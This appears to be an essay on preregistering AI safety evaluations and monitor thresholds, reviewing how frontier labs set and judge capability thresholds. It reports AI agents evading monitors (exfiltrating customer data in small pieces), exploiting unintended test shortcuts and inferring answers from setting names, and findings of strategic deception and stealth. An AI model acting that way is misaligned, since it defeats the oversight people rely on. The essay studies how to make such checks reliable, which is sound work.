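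Psychology adopted the practice after a crisis, which Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had appeared in 97% of the originals but appeared in only 36% of the repeats, and the effects were about half as large. Attention turned from fraud to researchers' ordinary habit of looking at the data before deciding whom to exclude, when to stop and which comparison to report. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) describe in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* how such habits led to 18 retractions at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings on eating had shaped public policy.

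Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration removes false positives, though researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### How a weak monitor passes

Suppose the team's rule is that a monitor passes if it misses none of 20 harmful transcripts. Recall that a monitor with a 10% miss rate manages this 12% of the time. Now give the team five independent attempts, each with 20 fresh transcripts and a revised monitor that is no better than the last. The chance of at least one pass is

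1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 48%.

If the team reports only the attempt that passed, a result no more informative than a coin toss looks like good evidence. In practice, the team would probably reuse the same 20 transcripts for each attempt. Luck would then help less, but the team could adjust the monitor to catch the specific transcripts it had missed, which is worse.

A team can get the same result without any new attempts. If it may drop one transcript that the monitor missed, on the grounds that the agent's behaviour wasn't really harmful, the weak monitor's chance of a clean record rises from 12% to 39%. If it may drop two, the chance is 68%. The team could also keep testing until it has seen 20 catches in a row. Any monitor that catches anything will eventually do this, and one that misses 10% needs 72 transcripts on average. Or the team could redefine the criterion, for example by counting an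 alarm raised after the damage as a catch.

With more cases, these tricks stop working. If the test requires 59 clean cases instead of 20, the weak monitor has only a 1% chance of passing in five attempts. In a test of 200 transcripts it would miss about 20, too many for anyone to plausibly explain away. A team that discloses its attempts can also correct for them. Keeping the weak monitor's overall chance of passing below 5% requires 44 clean cases per attempt if there are five attempts, and 29 if there is only one.

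Choosing the threshold itself after seeing the results is harder to correct for, and medical researchers have measured the effects. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question screening test for depression, with a standard cut-off of 10. Small studies often propose a different one. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 studies of depression screening. The typical study had only about 20 depressed participants, the same as the number of transcripts the team has. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one.

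Levis and colleagues tested how much of this was chance by pooling data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. They treated the pool as the whole population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample, they picked the cut-off that best separated people with depression from people without it. This cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100, which each had about ten depressed people, and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of depressed people that the test catches.

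| People in sample | Cut-off chosen from the sample | Cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

Fixing the cut-off removed almost all the bias, but it did not make 8 the right number. Levis and colleagues knew that 8 was best because they had the whole pool, and a team with 20 transcripts has nothing comparable. Choosing a bad threshold early doesn't make it any better, but it does give the team a nearly unbiased estimate of how badly the threshold performs.

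The team's own rule puts the alarm just below the lowest harmful score. This rule mostly avoids the problem, as long as the team would have applied it whatever the scores were.

### Stopping rules and reused test data

Researchers can't always wait until the end of a drug trial to check the results, because a harmful treatment should be stopped early. But if they test for an effect at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. The statistician Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule brings this chance back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 on each occasion. Other rules require overwhelming evidence early on and leave the final test close to the usual level. Researchers write their chosen rule into the protocol, and in many large trials an independent committee looks at the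 interim results instead of the investigators.

This problem is easier to handle in a monitor test. If passing requires 29 clean cases, the team can stop at the first miss without correcting for the early stop, since stopping there can only fail the monitor. The team does need a written rule for when it can stop and pass the monitor.

Test data also become less reliable with reuse. Each time the team checks a new version of the monitor on the same 20 transcripts, it learns something about those transcripts and starts, perhaps without noticing, to build a monitor that suits them. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed a remedy, the "reusable holdout", in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts work freely on one set of cases but can query a reserved set only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program returns the figure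 from the working set, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved cases. If the results differ, it returns the reserved figure with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. After they reach that limit, the analysts need new data.

The method suits large datasets. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the number of reserved cases. With 20 transcripts, each case moves the miss rate by five percentage points, so noise large enough to hide the effect of one transcript would also hide most of the differences the team cares about. A team with so few cases does better to use a test set only once. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, follows this rule. Its developers fixed the dataset, the scoring and the stopping criteria, capped the number of changes to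 the system, and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal test cases, they could not tune a later version on them and present the result as fresh confirmation.

### What to write down

A vague plan is little better than none. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, set out to check early preregistered psychology studies against their plans and had to set aside 11 of 38 plans. In some cases nobody could tell which version was final, and in others the plan left out basics such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. Thomas and colleagues suggest a useful standard for one part of the plan, the choice of models to test, which is that a stranger reading it should be able to decide whether any new model qualifies. For the monitor, an adequate record might look like this:

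| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | One finished task; near-identical transcripts from one incident count once |
| Scorer | Exact model version, full prompt and scoring code |
| Earlier attempts | Four previous prompts, with their results |
| Candidate thresholds | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65, tested from the lowest upwards |
| Error target | At most 15% of harmful transcripts missed, with 95% confidence |
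| Exclusions | Only transcripts that a logging fault cut short; two people who have not seen the scores decide |
| If no threshold passes | Staff review every transcript |
| Who decides | The head of security, with a named reviewer from outside the team |

The entry on earlier attempts comes from Vaccaro's template and is meant to stop teams from cheating by exploring freely and then registering whatever worked. Discarding fifteen prompts is not misconduct, but readers need to know about it. A team can still lie in this entry. The table also gives the order of testing, because fixed sequence testing requires one.

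The record should also cover what happens after a failure. Vaccaro's template allows for staged plans, in which researchers state beforehand what a given result will make them do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a model policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies the idea to capability thresholds. If a model reaches one of the listed scores, a named role or team tells the chief executive and an outside auditor, and stricter measures take effect immediately. If the developer then cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it halts further frontier development. For the monitor, the plan could distinguish several kinds of failure:

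| What turns up | Planned response |
|---|---|
| A miss just below the threshold, of a familiar kind | Add it to the calibration set, rerun the same procedure, and report the old and new thresholds |
| A miss far below the threshold, or a new kind of harm | Review the monitor's design before anyone changes the threshold; check similar transcripts by hand meanwhile |
| A period when the monitor was off or received incomplete transcripts | Repair it and score the missing period; leave the threshold alone |
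| More false alarms than reviewers can read for a month | Add reviewers or improve the monitor; raise the threshold only after a new calibration |

Under this plan, the transcript that scored 41, in which an agent copied customer data in small pieces, would lead to a design review. People can reasonably dispute whether that is the best response. Settling the question early helps because nobody yet knows which answer will delay a product or embarrass a colleague.

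### ShiftGuard as a worked case

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard follows most of this advice in a setting with plenty of data. It abstains when the image classifier seems unreliable, so that a person or a slower model can take over. Gogulapati used separate images for training the classifier, choosing its final version, building the reliability scores and calibrating the thresholds. The candidate thresholds were 21 evenly spaced percentiles of each score, taken from images outside the calibration set. With five scores and three calibration sizes, Gogulapati had fixed all 315 candidate rules before using any calibration labels.

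The selection rule was fixed as well. Among thresholds that met the error limit and accepted at least 20 calibration images, the procedure chose the one that accepted the most. If none qualified, the system accepted nothing, and Gogulapati reported its error rate as undefined instead of zero.

The study tested whether a new signal, based on how far an image lies from typical examples of its class, would improve on the classifier's own confidence. Adding the signal made the results worse. With a 5% error limit and 500 calibration images, the system accepted 67.7% of test images using the score that included the new signal, against 80.6% using one of the simple confidence scores. With a 10% limit and 1,000 images, the rates were almost equal, at 93.8% and 94.0%. Someone promoting the new signal could have reported only the 10% limit and called it a tie, even though that limit was easy to meet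 with a classifier that was wrong on just 7.1% of all test images. Gogulapati had to report both limits because both were named in advance. A later analysis of how much the results depended on the particular test images is labeled "post hoc".

The evidence that the steps happened in the right order is weaker. Gogulapati acknowledges that the saved files cannot fully establish the sequence, and a dated entry in an outside registry would have been more convincing. The experiment shows that the procedure is workable, but it covers only one dataset and one training run, so it provides little evidence about whether the same scores would perform best elsewhere.

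### Proposals for AI tests

AI experiments are unusually easy to steer toward a desired result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The versions showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. John Horton and other economists have argued that preregistration brings little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that people search hardest for a version that works when experiments are cheap. I think this is right for monitors, because harmful transcripts are scarce but testing a new prompt on the old ones costs almost nothing.

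Thomas and colleagues propose testing on a model that does not exist yet. They wrote 11 set-ups for two tasks with known answers. One task was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none. On March 25, 2026 they registered the set-ups, the thresholds for a false result, the exclusion rules and the criteria for eligible future models. Seven set-ups had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of those did not produce one on the first eligible model released afterwards. Seven is a small sample, but in a larger comparison across 20 models, false results also disappeared on the next model in nearly three quarters of cases. The approach suits capability thresholds because a company can easily publish its test and threshold before it trains the next model. A team with a monitor could likewise test on the next 20 harmful transcripts, if it can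 wait for them.

Other proposals concern safety thresholds directly. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, want experts to agree on capability thresholds while they design a test, because a dispute does far more harm at the final assessment than during design. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sets out a preregistered protocol for systems that block unsafe deployments, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to make the results look better. The paper reports no experiments. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a publicly verifiable plan made before the test.

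Companies' published reports have fallen short of these proposals. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers which results would change the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered these criteria beforehand. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concretely which results would change the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a verdict, and OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal.

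### Dangers nobody has seen before

The main objection is that nobody can specify the right test for an unfamiliar danger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety when the time comes. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

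A fixed test can mislead. On a virology test in which models picked a single answer, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, possibly because neither could get much higher in that format. When the test's developers later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A company bound to the first format would have seen no progress from o1 to o3. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes the general point that sticking strictly to a plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis.

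Defenders of preregistration reply that a plan may change, as long as the change is dated, explained and reported beside the original result. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of attitudes to AI in surgery, calls for a table that lists each planned decision, the change, the reason, and the result under the original plan. The virology scores show why the original result must still be reported. o3 would score above a 50% threshold in the old format and below it in the new one, so a company that reported only the new result could make a model look safer, even though the new format is the better test.

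The reply depends on people disclosing their changes, which they often fail to do. Of the 27 psychology studies that Claesen and colleagues could check, two followed their plans fully, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 left at least one deviation unmentioned. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found full adherence or full disclosure in 28% of its sample. METR's template therefore has a committee approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the developer publishes a log of them. Such a log can get long. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations, lists 147 amendments and four defective runs that the researchers halted and redid.

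A company can also settle much in advance even when it is uncertain about the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. Developers could revise the set as they learn more. Anthropic's policy is specific in places. One of its two triggers for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest pace over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trigger applies if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A company can also decide in advance what to do when its tests are inconclusive. Under METR's template, a developer that lacks reasonably strong evidence against a dangerous capability has to act as if the model has it.

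## The case for expert judgement with a safety margin

METR's template covers what a developer should do when its tests are inconclusive, as tests of dangerous capabilities usually are. But fixing that rule in advance doesn't settle where the threshold should be, because there is no known dangerous model to calibrate it on. The leading developers have experts describe the danger in words, choose tests that come close to measuring it, and decide how far below the threshold a model must be before the company treats it as safe.

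### From a sentence to a score

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Nobody can test for that directly, so the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into phases such as reconnaissance and delivery. One or two experts per attack then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could take over. With an outside partner, the company built hacking challenges that require the same skills. A model's score on these challenges is a proxy for how much it would lower attackers' costs, which is itself a proxy for expected harm.

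Google DeepMind had no historical data from which to calculate a threshold for the automation of AI research, so it instead set the level where its research suggested, "in a holistic sense", that stronger safeguards would be needed.

OpenAI has more numbers to show for biology. Its Preparedness Framework has a High level, which a model reaches if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and a Critical level above it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, each with what the company calls an indicative threshold:

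| Test | Questions | Threshold | Source of the threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
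| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

OpenAI set three of these thresholds at the score that about one expert in five would beat, but a small group of experts can only roughly estimate that score. With 12 scientists, the threshold falls close to the third-highest score. If the 12 are a random sample of their profession, there is an 11% chance that three or more of them belong to its top tenth, which would put the threshold well above where OpenAI wanted it. For most of its newer tests of the Critical level, the company relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes that setting these thresholds is difficult. Relying on experts therefore still means working from a small sample, of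 people instead of dangerous models.

### Alert thresholds and margins

An alert threshold is a test result set below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind uses it to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the company's next risk assessment. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to cover both the progress developers may make in the meantime and the error in the test. If experts think that danger begins at about 80 on a 100-point test, that a new generation of models may gain 20 points, and that the test may understate a model's ability by 10, the alert threshold should be 50.

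Models can easily cross a gap of this size in one generation. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in its first cyber set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 2.5 would not have triggered an alert set at 9, and Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered it with only one challenge left unsolved. In fact, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity, which gave the company time to build a harder set of challenges. Releases can also come quickly. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, to be below the High level for AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

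Google DeepMind applies the safety margin when it rules on whether a model has crossed the line, to allow for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threats. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies the safeguards for that level. Under this rule, an AI company has to show that its model is not dangerous, much as a drug company has to show that its drug works before selling it. However, Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on the margin, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence has to be.

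### Why leave it to experts?

The evidence about one model may include a multiple-choice score, three days of conversations with a biosecurity specialist, a trial with human volunteers, and an outside tester's report. Conformal calibration requires a common scale, which these don't have. An expert can weigh them together and notice when a score is misleading.

In the table of biology results, Astra scored 63% on the test of hands-on knowledge, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous questions, and the refusals lowered its score. Counting them as correct raises it to 90%. A company that had committed itself to the raw score would have taken the 63% as reassuring. Another biology test asked the model to find the one protein design in five that binds to its target. People reading the transcripts found that early versions of the model had inferred the number of correct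 answers from the name of a software setting, and OpenAI is retiring that test.

Experts can also set the default according to which error is worse. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Ordinary safeguards have an expected cost of pM. If strong safeguards would prevent the harm, their expected cost is (1 − p)F. The strong safeguards are the better choice when

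p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act when p exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable rule in the second case, where a small chance of danger is enough to justify the safeguards.

The team with 20 harmful transcripts could reason in the same way. If missing a harmful transcript is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary review, staff should read every transcript with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The 20 known scores do not show which monitor score corresponds to that probability. Security engineers could write a dozen subtle attacks they would try themselves, run them through the monitor, and set the alarm a little below the lowest score. This does not bound the miss rate, but it uses knowledge of attacks that nobody has caught yet. An alarm set at 55 simply as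 a precaution would still have missed the agent that scored 41 while copying customer data in small pieces.

### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 of 12, 0 of 13

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical levels. Several of the test results behind this conclusion are counts small enough to analyse by hand. The table gives two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, calculated as if the challenges were a random sample of similar ones.

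| Test | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cyber challenges, Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% |
| Hard cyber challenges, Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| New end-to-end cyberattacks | 0 of 13 | 0% to 25% |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 | 6% to 61% |
| Stealth | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 challenges put it above the alert threshold. On two of the 11, the model had found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts, decided that it could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them as solved. Without them, the score would have been 9. The experts resolved the doubtful cases on the side of caution, as defenders of expert judgement hope they will.

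The company relied heavily on the 0 of 13 result to conclude that the model was nevertheless below the critical level. These newer challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the agent has to get through several stages in a row. The one-sided 95% upper limit on Gemini 3 Pro's success rate is 21%. A model that could complete one such attack in ten would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take 29 challenges, all failed. The 13 challenges also cover seven types of attack, which leaves about two for each type.

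Repeated attempts make the result more reliable, but less so than one might expect. The company counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it lists 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro. If each attempt at a challenge had a 1% chance of success, all 75 would fail 47% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

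The ruling could still be right. Outside testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks, and nobody knows what success rate on such challenges would correspond to severe harm. The company also kept its cyber safeguards in place even though it ruled that the model was below the line, which reduces the harm a mistaken ruling could do. But a score of 0 of 13 is weaker evidence than the word "confirms" in the report implies.

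The results on situational awareness and stealth are even weaker evidence. Situational awareness here means noticing and using facts about one's own deployment, such as a limit on answer length. In the stealth challenges, the model has to pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion. One success in four is compatible with almost any underlying ability. Google DeepMind calls this area exploratory and has not tied it to explicit criteria for accepting risk, which is sensible. But the company relies on these results elsewhere in the same report. Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, and the company replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. The scores within each challenge are more detailed than the counts, and they were similar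 to those of earlier models, but 15 challenges are still weak evidence that severe harm is very unlikely.

### Astra: from doubt to confirmation in 25 days

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the views of experts.

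OpenAI took precautions before it had resolved the doubt. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

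OpenAI's evidence shows why a single benchmark would not have been enough. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra achieved full control in 39.0% of cases, against 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's published scores.

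Estimates based on twenty flaws still have a wide margin of error. Treating 39% as roughly 8 of 20 gives a confidence interval from 19% to 64%, and treating 11.5% as roughly 2 of 20 gives 1% to 32%. The intervals overlap, but both models faced the same flaws, so the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is more striking than either percentage.

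OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of an operating system, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

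Such demonstrations don't need a large sample, because breaking into a hardened browser once shows that a model can do it, whatever its success rate. Failures are weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that when Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra, the lab had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Yet no successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. The "cannot rule out" rule is more workable than it sounds because a few cases can show that a model has crossed the threshold but can hardly ever show that it hasn't.

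OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence met the first condition, which refers to "many" systems. Its own experts had tested a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests also found previously unknown flaws in mobile phones and cloud databases, but not in fully hardened ones. A company that wanted to stay below Critical could have argued that these systems did not count as "many". OpenAI chose the cautious reading, even though this delayed parts of the model's development and release.

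### Trials with human volunteers

Because a company cannot let a model carry out a biological attack in a laboratory, the closest substitute is an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps people. The organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the model, often with its safeguards removed. Graders score the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

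Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes such a trial. Volunteers had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The group without a model averaged 25%. The company's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times that score, or 70%.

| Model | Average score | Uplift over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
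| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, and every volunteer who used it made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless gave it the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. For Sonnet 4, it did rule out that need. The error bars support both decisions. If the ± figures are margins of error, Opus 4's true average could be between 50% and 76%, a range that includes the 70% threshold, while Sonnet 4's range ends at 53%. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because the threshold was within the measurement error, which makes this perhaps the clearest case of using a safety margin.

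However, a threshold set as a ratio is sensitive to small changes in the baseline. If the group without a model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.86 times, which is above the threshold. Small trials cannot measure an average that precisely. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has ten volunteers, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Halving that margin takes 40 volunteers in each group.

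Even a test with hundreds of people leaves some uncertainty. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online to test whether Gemini could manipulate them. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and 189 read flashcards with arguments instead. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and whether people would sign a petition or donate. The models did better than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold. With groups of this size, researchers can measure a difference in a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, to within about nine percentage points when roughly half the people sign.

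Also, someone who can draft a plan may still be unable to carry it out. Experts disagree about how much laboratory skill an attacker can learn from text, and this affects every biology result in the companies' reports. Panoplia Laboratories tested the question directly in a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. Google DeepMind took the preliminary results into account for Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and other companies' models.

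Because uplift trials are expensive, Anthropic now runs them only on models below the frontier, where the result could show that lighter safeguards are enough. Its most capable models get ASL-3 safeguards by default, so the company doesn't have to run a trial to prove they are dangerous.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's decision about research automation for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the approach at its weakest. The company asked whether the model could fully automate AI research, and used the abilities of an entry-level researcher as an early marker. It could no longer answer the question with its tests. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613. The threshold for ruling out the ability was 0.6, a figure based on the test designer's judgement.

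Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and software around the model could, within three months, turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold. They pointed out that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task alone and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These observations are much more useful than the count of 16, and only people who work with a model every day could have made them.

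METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 who considered it unlikely and one who had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

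The company did not follow up with the other 11, any of whom might also have misunderstood the question. If only the worrying answers are rechecked, their number can only fall. The same flaw arises when a team reconsiders only the transcripts that its monitor missed. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. The survey's wording was also leading. Anthropic presented the survey as an input to ruling the capability in or out, and in the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

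The choice of answers was a more serious problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a million would have ticked the same box. Under the formula that weighs misses against false alarms, 50% is the right threshold only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is surely not Anthropic's view of automated AI research. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the company needed to know whether the chance was below 1%, which an answer of "unlikely" could not establish.

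A larger survey would not have fixed this, although 16 people is also a small sample. Five of 16 having doubts is compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of comparable staff having them. Colleagues at one company also don't form their views independently, because they use the same model, read the same internal results and hear one another's opinions. METR was already sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on programmers' productivity accurately at all, because of its own trials on the question.

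METR also found a gap in the argument. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction would not fully automate research, but it could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous. This possibility was not remote, because staff already estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had to decide before release, when it couldn't yet draw on months of public use. A later model could get the same kind of survey result and be dangerous.

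### Always or never

The "cannot rule out" rule has no stated error rate, and critics can object that it is too strict or too loose. Taken literally, it should apply to every model, since no number of failed tests proves that a model lacks an ability. But a company that reads the rule loosely can always decide that it has seen enough, so the rule need never apply.

In OpenAI's tests of legitimate security work, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed only 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A company that imposed safeguards like these on every model would make its weaker models less useful to honest users without making them safer, and its rating would no longer distinguish one model from another.

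In practice, companies do draw distinctions. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement but put GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on the same day, below that level. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The rule also takes effect when it is inconvenient, as it did for Opus 4 and Astra. It is much harder to establish whether the rule triggers at the right times, because misses can go unnoticed.

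The more realistic danger is that a company never concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. When a test fails to rule out an ability, the company can keep looking for other evidence until it finds some that is reassuring. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. The later analysis may well have been better. But with Opus 4.6 too, the first result was over the threshold and the next source of evidence put the model back under it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but he concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's was worse.

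A number attached to a capability ruling is an opinion, and calling it an error rate would suggest more evidence than anybody has. Suppose a company rules on four models a year in four areas of risk and claims that each ruling of "safe" has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Even if the rulings were independent and every mistake came to light, the company would need 299 such rulings without a mistake to support the claim with 95% confidence. At 16 rulings a year, that would take almost 19 years.

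Expert opinion is still worth recording. METR recommends that future surveys offer an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or let people give any percentage. Experts could state their probabilities separately before discussing them, and the company could publish the whole range next to the level at which it had promised to act. Outsiders could then see whether the company cleared a model because the experts thought danger unlikely or because they had no way to express a small doubt on the form. The company could also list in advance which further evidence would count toward ruling an ability out, so that one unwelcome result did not start an open-ended search for more evidence.

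Outside testers can check the judgement while there is still time to change it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request. Such checks depend on somebody asking for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

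## The case for retuning after a failure

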